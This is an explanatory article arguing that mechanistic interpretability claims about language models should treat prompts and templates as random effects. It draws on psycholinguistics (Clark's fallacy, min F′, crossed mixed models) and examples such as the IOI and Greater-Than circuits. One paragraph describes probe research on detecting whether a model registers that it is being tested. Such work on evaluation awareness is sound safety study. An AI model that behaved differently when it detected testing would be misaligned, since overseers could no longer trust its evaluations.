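# Treating prompts as random effects when generalizing mechanistic claims

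## Prompts, templates and mechanistic claims

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that aims to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Its results are mechanistic claims, statements about which parts of a model produce a behaviour and how. Researchers run the model on a set of prompts, often a few hundred, and measure what happens inside. They tend to state the result as a fact about the model, although their evidence covers only those prompts. Psycholinguists, who test people on samples of words and sentences, faced the same problem half a century ago. They addressed it by treating the test materials as a random effect, that is, as a sample from a larger population whose variation belongs in the error bar.

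### A circuit for one small task

A competent language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does it. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another.

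"Interpretability in the Wild" tests GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences, made by filling 15 templates with names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a short hand-made list of common words. In 99.3% of these sentences, the model gave the name that appeared once a higher probability than the repeated name. The paper reports 26 attention heads that account for most of this behavior. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

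The main tool behind results of this kind is activation patching. An activation is the set of numbers that a component puts out while the model processes a prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs, which for the apple sentence look like this:

1. Clean run: give the model the original sentence, where the answer is "Mary", and save the activations.
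2. Corrupted run: give it a near copy with a different answer. If Mary does the giving in the second half, the answer becomes "John".
3. Patched run: give it the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

The experimenter then checks how far the output has moved back towards "Mary", and repeats the third run for the next component. The usual yardstick is the logit difference, LD. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a candidate next word, and LD here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda scale the effect of a patch as

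$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean answer completely. With invented numbers, if the clean run gives +4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run −2, the component has recovered 2 of 8 points, an effect of 0.25.

Patching also works in the other direction, with corrupted activations going into a clean run, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that putting clean activations into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse shows which ones are necessary for it. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing. Wang and colleagues patched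 clean runs with corrupted activations taken from sentences with three unrelated names. They confined each patch to a chosen path through the network and averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Patching can only detect components that respond to what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with a sentence about Joe Biden, which finds the components that represent which politician is named but misses those that only represent that the answer should be a country. They warn that patching results don't support claims about behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used.

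### Circuits and faithfulness

The 26 heads form a circuit. A model is a graph in which the nodes are components, such as attention heads, and the edges carry information between them; a circuit is a subgraph that researchers hold responsible for some task. The test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with uninformative ones, and see whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness measures how much survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

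$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is a performance measure such as the logit difference, *C* is the circuit, *N* the full network, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the empty baseline. GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

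That 87% is an average, and scores vary widely between prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) computed the figure for each prompt. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Sentences that name the giver first scored systematically higher than sentences that name the receiver first. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a substantially higher figure than averaging first and then taking the percentage.

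Newer methods automate the search for a circuit but depend on the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the common workflow. An algorithm scores every edge on every prompt, averages each edge's scores over the dataset, and returns a single circuit, the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more, on held-out prompts. They also point out that a "task" in this literature has no formal specification beyond the dataset that represents it, so a circuit "for IOI" is a circuit for a particular collection of IOI sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and found that the circuit changes when the prompts change.

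### Directions and behaviour

Other mechanistic claims are about a direction rather than a particular set of components. The activations at one layer are a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. To find a direction for a concept, researchers run the model on prompts that express the concept and on prompts that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a probe direction, and a new prompt counts as expressing the concept if its activation lies far along it.

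Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examines the use of this method to detect whether a model registers that someone is testing it, which matters for AI safety. The method contrasts prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that read like ordinary use, and the reported score is how well the direction separates new examples of the two. Noël's experiments keep the task text the same and change only the framing around it. The wrapper is the pair of contrasted framings. Noël observes that the method has no rule for choosing a wrapper, and that readers can't tell from the published score which one was used.

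A steering vector usually comes from the same subtraction, but researchers use it to change the model's behaviour. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) defines it as a vector added to a hidden representation during the model's run to push the model towards a desired trait. Such a vector can come from very few prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises common recipes, including Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs.

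Behavioural evaluations, which score only what the model writes or chooses, also depend on wording. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), an evaluation of Google's Gemma 4, gives the model two blocks of text that recommend different answers. It tests this disagreement under ten conditions that vary the headings, the phrasing of the blocks and the number of times a cue appears. Since the content is constant, any difference between conditions comes from presentation, and testing only one condition could not have revealed it.

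### Templates, fillers and repeated outputs

Each prompt is an item, the counterpart of a single word or sentence in a psycholinguistic experiment. Most items in interpretability datasets are generated from templates rather than written independently. A template is a sentence frame with slots, which a program fills with names, nouns or numbers, so a few templates can easily produce an enormous number of items. Even if only the names vary, 15 IOI templates and 100 names give 15 × 2 × 100 × 99 = 297,000 different sentences, counting both orders in which a template can introduce the two people.

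Some of the 15 templates are also nearly identical. In three of them, two people go to a place and one gives the other an object, and only the opening differs ("Then", "Afterwards" or "After the lunch"). Two more describe a long argument and differ by little more than a full stop.

The other classic dataset has a single template. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and checked whether it favoured end years above 32. They made 10,000 items for measuring the behaviour by drawing the noun from a pool of 120 and varying the century and start year. They used 490 items for the patching maps that first identified the important components. The circuit they found kept 89.5% of the model's performance.

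They then tried other wordings. Ablating everything but the original circuit preserved 98.8% of performance on a sentence about when something started and ended, 88.9% on one about a price range, and 67.8% on a bare list of rising years. Testing more nouns in the original template could not have revealed that drop.

Later IOI datasets differ considerably in how they distribute their items. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) keeps the 15 frames but balances them, with 100 fillings for each frame in each name order. Mueller and colleagues used 43 templates, with no templates or fillers shared between the training and test sets. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), a search for structure shared between models, includes a test on 27 held-out frames with 40 new names.

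| Dataset | Templates | Items | Items per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Wang and colleagues | 15 | 100,000 | about 6,700 |
| Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| IOI, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* | 15 | 3,000 | 200 |
| IOI, Mueller and colleagues | 43 | 40,000 | about 930 |
| IOI held-out test, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* | 27 | 1,026 | 38 |

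Repeated runs of the same prompt can form one more layer below the filler. Patching experiments measure logits, which are essentially the same every time the model processes a given prompt, so one run per prompt is enough. Evaluations of generated text usually let the model pick its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), a study of what chatbots write about brands, therefore labels every score with both the prompt and the repetition it came from. Repeating a prompt ten times produces ten scores but does not increase the number of prompts sampled.

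### Fixed and random effects

Suppose a commuter times two routes to work on several mornings to find out which is faster. The route is a fixed effect because there are only two routes and the conclusion is only about them. The morning is a random effect because the commuter wants to use the timed mornings to learn about future ones.

Now suppose that 200 colleagues also drive both routes, all on the same three mornings. The averages for those mornings will be very precise. But if roadworks blocked one of the routes on two of the mornings, the averages will be misleading however many drivers take part, and only adding more mornings would help. A dataset with 100,000 items and 15 templates has a similar structure, with templates corresponding to mornings and fillers to drivers.

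One analysis can include both fixed and random effects. To compare several language models on a shared set of questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the language model as a fixed effect, since the comparison concerns only those models, and treats question clusters and the questions within them as random effects.

Treating prompts as a random effect means treating them as a sample from a prompt population, which is all the prompts a claim is supposed to cover. Researchers rarely specify this population. If Wang and colleagues had claimed only that 26 heads complete these 15 templates, the templates would be a fixed effect and their choice would add no uncertainty. For the much broader claim about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in English, the 15 templates are a sample. The sample isn't random, because the researchers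 wrote the templates by hand and no list of all such sentences exists to draw from. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized his colleagues for generalizing to a whole language with statistics that covered only the words they had tested, and Noël makes the same criticism of probes built from a single wrapper.

To generalize a mechanistic claim beyond the prompts tested, researchers need to know how to include variation between prompts in the error bar, and how many prompts, from how many templates, the claim requires. A separate empirical question is how often published findings fail on new prompts.

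## The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist E. B. Coleman described the problem in 1964. His colleagues calculated significance tests over participants, which assess whether new participants would show the same effect, but drew conclusions about words and sentences in general. Clark took up the argument in 1973 and named the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. He said that "almost everyone" in language research was committing it, as quoted by Meuffels and van den Bergh (2005) in a Dutch article on the same problem.

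### Two experimenters and their words

Clark illustrated the fallacy with a thought experiment. Two experimenters want to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs. Each picks a different set of nouns and verbs, times participants as they read them, and runs a significance test. One finds that people read nouns faster, while the other finds that they read verbs faster, and both results are equally significant.

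This can easily happen. Suppose that nouns and verbs take equally long to read on average, but that single words vary around the average with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds (ms). Each experimenter picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The gap between the mean reading times of the nouns and verbs in such a sample has a standard deviation of √(40²/20 + 40²/20), about 13 ms, so a gap of 15 ms is not unusual.

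Now suppose 100 participants read these words. Because they all read the same words, they all tend to show the 15 ms gap. If the difference between nouns and verbs varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 50 ms, the standard error over participants is 50/√100 = 5 ms. The gap is then three standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.003, even though it comes entirely from the choice of words.

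With these numbers, a test over participants gives a false positive 47% of the time instead of the intended 5%. About one in nine pairs of experimenters will get significant results in opposite directions. Recruiting more people raises the false-positive rate, from 21% with 25 participants to 70% with 400, because the standard error shrinks while the accidental gap between the chosen words stays the same.

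The argument behind the example runs as follows:

1. The claim is about a whole class of language, such as nouns, which nobody can test in full.
2. The words in the experiment are a sample from that class, and other words would have served equally well.
3. Words within a class differ, so the average of a sample differs by chance from the average of the class.
4. A test over participants leaves this chance difference out of its error term.

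A significant result on such a test is therefore evidence about new people reading the same words. It gives no assurance about new words.

The third premise is an empirical matter, and Meuffels and van den Bergh give an example from their own work. They asked secondary-school pupils to rate the reasonableness of short arguments on a scale from 1 to 7. Some arguments contained a *tu quoque*, in which a speaker dismisses a criticism because the critic does the same thing. The researchers wrote four fragments with this fallacy and four without, and tried to make them otherwise equivalent. The average ratings still differed between fragments of the same type, sometimes by a lot. If the researchers had used only one pair of fragments, they would have concluded either that pupils don't mind the fallacy or, as predicted, that they do, depending on which pair they used.

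### F1, F2 and min F′

Psychologists of the time mostly tested such differences with an F ratio, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation that chance would produce. With two conditions, F is the squared ratio of the difference to its standard error. A researcher can calculate it in two ways from the same reading times.

The by-participant test, F1, treats the words as fixed. The researcher averages over words, so that each participant has one average time for nouns and one for verbs, and F1 is large if the difference between them is consistent across participants. The by-item test, F2, treats the participants as fixed. The researcher averages over participants, so that each word has a single time, and F2 is large if the difference between nouns and verbs is large relative to the spread of words within each type.

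Clark wanted a test in which both were random. The proper statistic for this, F′, requires the complete table of every participant's response to every word. He recommended a lower bound for it, min F′, which needs only the two ordinary results:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

The formula is easier to understand when inverted, as 1/min F′ = 1/F1 + 1/F2. With two conditions, this is equivalent to adding the squared standard errors from the two tests. Min F′ is a lower bound on F′ because both error terms include the noise in individual responses, so the sum counts that noise twice.

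Suppose that 20 participants read 10 nouns and 10 verbs, and that the nouns are 20 ms faster on average:

| Test | Value | Standard error of the 20 ms difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (participants random) | 6.0 | 8.2 ms | 0.02 |
| F2 (words random) | 5.0 | 8.9 ms | 0.04 |
| min F′ (both random) | 2.7 | 12.1 ms | 0.11 |

The last p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom in the error term, which Clark's method approximates as

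$$\frac{(F_1+F_2)^2}{F_1^2/n_2 + F_2^2/n_1}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the error degrees of freedom for F1 and F2. Here they are 19 and 18, and the formula gives about 36.

Both ordinary tests are significant at the 5% level, but the combined test is not. This can happen because a difference can be large compared with the uncertainty about people and the uncertainty about words separately, but not compared with both together.

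### Published findings and later practice

Clark applied this test to well-known experiments by Herbert Rubenstein and colleagues, in which participants decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was an English word. One of the conclusions was that people recognize words with several unrelated meanings faster. Once Clark included the variation between words, the experiments no longer gave reliable evidence for most of their main conclusions. He found similar weaknesses in other studies of how people store word meanings. His reanalysis showed that the published results could have come from chance in the choice of words, but not that the effects were false.

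Psycholinguists used min F′ for a while and then gradually stopped using it. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, reviewed five volumes of the *Journal of Memory and Language* (1993 to 1997) and found 124 relevant articles. Of these, 120 reported only F1 and F2, and the other four also reported min F′. Researchers had come to accept an effect if both separate tests were significant, which is the rule that fails in the table above.

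This had been avoidable for two decades. In 1976, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and counted how often each test found one. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 each gave at least ten times as many false positives as they should. Requiring both to be significant worked well when only the words varied or only participants' responses to the treatment varied. When both varied, as one would expect in most experiments, it let through too many false positives.

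Forster and Dickinson also found a drawback to Clark's recommendation. When neither source of variation was present, min F′ gave false positives only about 1% of the time, against a target of 5%, so it would also miss some real effects. They suggested that a researcher who gets a non-significant min F′ should first check whether both kinds of variation are present. If either is undetectable, the researcher may instead require both F1 and F2 to be significant.

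### Objections to treating words as random

Some critics rejected the second premise. Wike and Church objected in 1976 that experimenters rarely draw their words at random, although random-effects statistics assume they do. Jacob Cohen, a psychologist known for his work on statistical power, took up the same point in *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976), where Clark also answered his critics.

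This objection applies equally to participants. As Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) point out in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, psycholinguists usually test whoever is available around their own university. Psycholinguists still treat these people as a random effect because they want to learn about language users in general. They should treat language materials the same way, since speakers can combine words without limit and no experiment can contain all possible sentences.

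Meuffels and van den Bergh describe a substitution test for telling random factors from fixed ones. A factor is random if a researcher could swap one of its levels for another without changing the research question. In a study comparing nouns and verbs, for example, replacing one noun with another leaves the question intact, but replacing the nouns with adjectives changes it.

Wike and Church still have a point about the limits of the calculation. An experimenter who picks only short, concrete nouns can't use an F ratio to draw conclusions about long, abstract ones. Treating words as random accounts for chance variation in which words are sampled but not for bias in how the experimenter chose them, so the error bar is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

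Raaijmakers and colleagues raised a different objection, about experimental design. Clark's noun and verb lists contain unrelated words, so one list can easily be harder than the other. Many experiments avoid this by matching each word in one condition with a word of similar length and frequency in the other, or by counterbalancing, so that the same word appears in both conditions for different participants. For example, a study of whether a related word speeds up recognition might show "butter" after "bread" to half the participants and after "nurse" to the rest. If "butter" is an easy word, it is easy in both conditions, so its ease doesn't bias the comparison. Raaijmakers and colleagues concluded that F1 is the right test for such designs and that min F′ is needlessly strict. They kept min F′ for designs in which words vary at random between conditions.

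Their argument is right about the difficulty of words, but an experiment can also go wrong because the effect itself varies between items. "Bread" might help a great deal with "butter", while other related pairs help very little. *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) considers a counterbalanced experiment in which only some of the items show the effect. Counterbalancing can't cancel this variation, because the difference the experimenter is measuring is itself what varies. Activation patching has the same problem. Its clean and corrupted prompts are matched in almost every word, but the effect of patching can still vary from pair to pair.

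Matching also narrows the claim. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on the dispute, objects that restricting the items also restricts the population to which the result generalizes. Few words may have a good partner, and those that do may be unusual. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, a paper on spoken-word recognition, adds that choosing a subset from a larger pool of items is one more decision that can bias the result. Most psycholinguists match whole lists on average length or frequency rather than pairing individual words. Two lists with the same averages can still differ in other ways, so this looser matching doesn't establish that F1 is enough.

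Meuffels and van den Bergh argue that whoever makes a general claim has to support it. They reject a last defence of single-text experiments, which is that critics who doubt a result holds for other texts can run the experiment with other texts or wait for a meta-analysis. They compare the single-text experiment to a man who claims that women have no sense of humour and offers his wife as evidence. A later meta-analysis may not support the claim, because studies that use different texts usually also differ in their questions and participants, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

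### Crossed random effects

Much of the argument about F1, F2 and min F′ came from the limits of the statistics available in 1973. Researchers can now fit a mixed-effects model, which includes both fixed and random effects and estimates the size of each source of variation from the individual responses. Baayen and colleagues introduced many psycholinguists to a version with crossed random effects, at a time when most textbooks dealt mainly with nested ones. Two random effects are crossed if every level of one can occur with every level of the other, as when all participants read all words. They are nested if each level of one belongs to a single level of the other, as when each pupil attends one school.

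For an experiment with two conditions, the model is

$$y_{ij} = (\beta_0 + s_{0i} + w_{0j}) + (\beta_1 + s_{1i} + w_{1j})\,x + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *y* is the time participant *i* takes on word *j*, and *x* is 0 in one condition and 1 in the other. The fixed effects are β₀, the average time in the first condition, and β₁, the average effect of moving to the second. *s*₀ and *w*₀ are random intercepts, which describe how slow a particular participant or word is in general. *s*₁ and *w*₁ are random slopes, which describe how far the effect for that participant or word is from the average. ε is the noise in a single response.

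Baayen and colleagues work through a small artificial dataset, in which three participants each respond to three words under two conditions. A first word appears before the one to be judged, with either a long or a short delay between them. The first participant takes 475 ms on the first word after a short delay, and the authors built that number from these parts:

| Part | Contribution (ms) |
|---|---|
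| Average time with a long delay | 522.2 |
| Average effect of a short delay | −19.0 |
| Random intercept: a fast participant | −26.2 |
| Random intercept: an easy word | −28.3 |
| Random slope: a short delay helps this participant less | +11.0 |
| Noise | +15.4 |

A researcher has only the total and must estimate its parts. Fitting the model to all 18 responses gave an average effect of −18.9 ms with a standard error of 8.3 ms.

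That standard error follows from the variances. If *n* participants each respond once to each of *m* words in both conditions, then

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{s_1}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{w_1}}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{nm}$$

For the example, this is 136.5/3 + 0 + (2 × 102.3)/9 = 68.2, and the square root is 8.3. The middle term is zero because Baayen and colleagues built the data so that the effect was the same for every word. The random intercepts don't appear in the formula because every person and every word occurs in both conditions, so differences in people's speed and words' difficulty cancel out. Raaijmakers and colleagues were right about this part of the matching argument.

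Suppose the effect had also varied between words (by-word random slopes), with a standard deviation of 12 ms, about the same as the estimate for participants. That would add 144/3 = 48 to the squared standard error and raise the standard error to 10.8 ms. The effect would then be 1.8 standard errors from zero instead of 2.3. Testing more participants would not reduce the added term, which shrinks only as the number of words grows.

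Mixed models also handle missing responses better than the older methods, and they replace two partial tests with one. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* compares them with traditional analyses of variance on simulated and real data, and reports a lower risk of false positives with mixed models.

### How many random slopes to include

Researchers can still commit the fallacy when they fit a mixed model. A researcher who includes random intercepts for words but no random slopes assumes that the effect is the same for every word. In 2013 Barr and colleagues argued, from theory and simulations, that researchers testing a hypothesis should use the maximal model, which includes every random slope the design allows. Leaving out slopes that belonged in the model, as many researchers did, greatly increased the rate of false positives.

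Matuschek and colleagues replied in 2017 that the maximal model makes a test less likely to detect a true effect when the slopes vary very little. They proposed starting with many random effects and keeping those that improve the fit. In their simulations, this detected more real effects without producing more false positives for data typical of the field.

The small example from Baayen and colleagues shows the difficulty of both keeping and dropping random-effect terms. Their first fit gave a correlation of exactly −1 between the participants' intercepts and slopes, a sign that the model had more parameters than 18 responses could support. Removing that correlation reduced the standard error from 8.3 to 7.0 ms. They then removed the slopes completely, and the fit did not get significantly worse (p = 0.23). But they had put the slopes into the data themselves, and the dataset was too small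 to reveal them.

Selecting a model from the data is riskiest in small samples, where a researcher can easily mistake weak evidence of variation for evidence that there is none. If the claim is that an effect holds across items, the by-item random slope measures how much the effect varies between them. The slope should stay in the model unless there is good evidence that this variation is negligible.

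### Beyond linguistics

The argument also applies to items other than words, and Judd, Westfall and Kenny brought it to social psychology in 2012. In experiments on prejudice, for instance, researchers often show participants photographs of particular Black and white people and draw conclusions about how participants respond to the two groups. The photographs are a sample, just as nouns are, and Judd and colleagues showed that tests which ignore this can be badly biased. If 20 photographs of each group varied as much as the words in the invented reading experiment, such a test with 100 participants would again produce false positives 47% of the time.

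Brain imaging has the same problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalysed functional magnetic resonance imaging experiments and found much smaller standardized effects once the model treated the stimuli as random. It attributes this to the experiments having fairly large samples of people but small sets of stimuli. The paper observes that most researchers would hesitate to compare five very different people in one condition with five in another, but they routinely do this with stimuli. In research on reasoning, *Intuitive Logic Revisited* treats logic problems as a random effect because researchers usually want to learn about syllogisms in general, not only the ones they happened to use.

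Tal Yarkoni extended the argument to almost everything about an experiment. In a paper first circulated in 2019, he argued that psychologists routinely draw very broad conclusions from a few experiments under narrow conditions, and rarely say where they expect the effect to stop. Besides the stimuli, the task, instructions, experimenter and laboratory could all have been different, but a standard analysis treats them as fixed. One of his examples was a replication project in which many laboratories tested whether describing a face makes it harder to recognize later. The project had a very large number of participants, but they all watched the same video of a robbery. Its narrow error bar therefore applied to new viewers of that video, but not to other videos or faces.

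*Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* traces similar worries to an earlier period of self-criticism in social psychology. It quotes one critic, Epstein, who doubted that even a replicable result would hold up across minor changes in the stimuli.

Yarkoni proposed that researchers either vary more of these conditions and model them as random, or make much more modest claims. Daniël Lakens replied that this misdescribes the purpose of many experiments. He argued that psychologists often work deductively, deriving a prediction from a theory and trying to refute it under specific conditions. They don't need a random sample of all conditions for that, because if a theory predicts an effect for any video, the absence of the effect for one video counts against the theory. Researchers can use later experiments to find out where the theory fails.

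Lakens gives a good defence of experiments that test a prediction made in advance, particularly when the prediction fails. The defence is weaker when the prediction succeeds, because a success with one video may only reflect something unusual about that video. It is weakest when researchers had no prediction and found the effect by searching through their data, which is how they usually find a circuit.

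## Which claims about a model require random prompts

A reading experiment samples both people and words, but an experiment on GPT-2 small has only one participant, the model. Testing more copies would add no information, because every copy produces the same activations for the same prompt. The by-participant test, F1, therefore has no counterpart in a study of one model. Prompts are the main source of replication, and a researcher who treats them all as fixed has almost no other variation to calculate an error bar from.

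Clark's argument applies to claims about models if the claim extends beyond the tested prompts, if other prompts would have served equally well, and if the result varies from prompt to prompt. The first two conditions depend on what the researchers claim, but the third is empirical and can fail. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used ten English stories of about 1,000 words each to measure how strongly attention heads in some small models attend to the preceding token (a word or piece of a word). The heads behaved very consistently from one story to the next, so an eleventh story would probably have changed little. By contrast, the faithfulness of the IOI circuit differs by tens of percentage points between prompts.

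### Repeated outputs

Repeated outputs to one prompt don't count as new items, because they measure the same item again, like timing the same person on the same word twice. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, distinguishes repetitions from stimuli by purpose, since researchers often want to extend their conclusions to other stimuli but not to other repetitions of the same experience.

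Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured the two kinds of variation separately. They gave 12 language models ten prompts that all asked for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 outputs for each combination of model and prompt. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each output. They then divided the variance among its sources:

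| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated outputs to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Variance between models is irrelevant to a claim about one model, so the other three rows can be rescaled to total 100%. Repeated outputs then account for about 18% of the variance in originality and 69% of the variance in the number of ideas. Running a single prompt 100 times averages away nearly all of that 18% but gives no information about the other 82%.

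The prompt share in this experiment is probably larger than ordinary paraphrasing would produce. Five of the ten prompts used deliberately different strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. Four others made only minor changes, such as rephrasing the request or adding typing errors, and their responses scored about the same for originality as those to the plain version. All ten prompts concerned the same bottle, so the experiment doesn't show how much originality varies between tasks.

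Prompt wording can matter very little. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, while all effects of prompt wording together accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls first for more questions and then for more wordings.

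Running each prompt more than once still helps separate the sources of variance. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompt changes, uses one run per prompt, so it can't separate the effect of a rewording from random variation in the output, and it treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which runs reasoning tests repeatedly, attributes only about 1% of variance to repeats. That share appears to cover only differences between runs in overall benchmark performance. Differences between outputs to the same question would fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

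When researchers compare two models on the same questions, much of the difference in question difficulty cancels out, so variation between repeated outputs matters more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in such paired comparisons, the noise from repeated outputs is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

### Four kinds of claim

Medical researchers face the same choice between fixed and random effects when several doctors read the same set of scans. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* lets them treat the doctors, the scans or both as random, depending on the research question. It recommends at least four doctors for a conclusion about doctors in general. With fewer, it advises treating the doctors as fixed and limiting the conclusion to those doctors. In evaluations of language models, Messing treats test items and prompt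 wordings as random, and the model and its temperature as fixed. Temperature controls how random the outputs are, and Messing compares it to a dose.

For a mechanistic claim, the decision depends on the exact wording. Take the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien found with a single template about something that lasted from one year to another. At least four different claims could follow from it:

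| Kind of claim | Example | Templates | Fillers | Statistic it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | GPT-2 small completes some of these sentences with this circuit | Fixed | Fixed | The result on the tested prompts, against a control such as random circuits of the same size |
| Restricted | It completes this template with this circuit, whatever the noun and years | Fixed | Random | The mean over fillers, with an error bar from the spread between fillers |
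| Average | It typically compares numbers with this circuit | Random | Random | The mean over templates, with an error bar from the spread between templates |
| Near-universal | It almost always compares numbers with this circuit | Random | Random | The share of new prompts, from many templates, that pass a set threshold, with a lower confidence bound |

The published numbers support the restricted claim much better than the average claim. On the original template, the circuit kept 89.5% of the model's performance, and with thousands of possible fillings, the estimate for that template can have a very narrow error bar. The average claim has only four data points, the original template and the three other wordings that Hanna and colleagues tried, which scored 98.8%, 88.9% and 67.8%. The mean of the four is 86%, and if they were a random sample of templates, the 95% confidence interval would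 run from about 65% to 107%. They weren't a random sample, and the researchers found the circuit on the original template, so even this interval is probably too optimistic.

For the near-universal claim, suppose a wording passes if the circuit keeps at least 80% of performance. Three of the four wordings pass. The one failure is evidence against "almost always" but doesn't refute it, since a circuit that passed on 95% of wordings would still fail on at least one of four about 19% of the time.

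An existence claim needs no sample, because one genuine case is enough. It does need a control, because a researcher who searches thousands of edges will find some subgraph that fits a handful of prompts. One genuine case is also enough to refute a universal claim, so Lakens's defence of narrow experiments fully applies to existence claims.

Even when measured perfectly, an average effect doesn't show whether the effect occurs on almost every prompt. A patching effect that averages 0.5 could be 0.5 on every prompt, or 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (Ince, Kay and Schyns, 2022) recommends that psychologists test each participant separately and estimate the proportion of the population that would show the effect, called its prevalence. With prompts in place of participants, prevalence is the natural statistic for claims that an effect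 "almost always" occurs.

A study of one template cannot support an average claim, however it is analyzed, because one template gives no information about the spread between templates. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports a survey of 100 brain-imaging articles, of which more than 60 clearly needed to treat their stimuli as random. Many of the others could not have done so, for example because they used a single stimulus per condition.

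The same choice applies to benchmark scores. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

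Whether prompts are treated as fixed or random can change a conclusion, as it did for GSM-Symbolic. GSM-Symbolic took 100 school maths problems, made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Scores fell consistently on the variants, and the paper concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning. That claim is about maths problems in general, so the 100 problems are a sample. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and treated the problems as a random effect. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. The other 12 models may still have got worse by an amount too small to detect with 100 problems.

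### Counting with GPT-4

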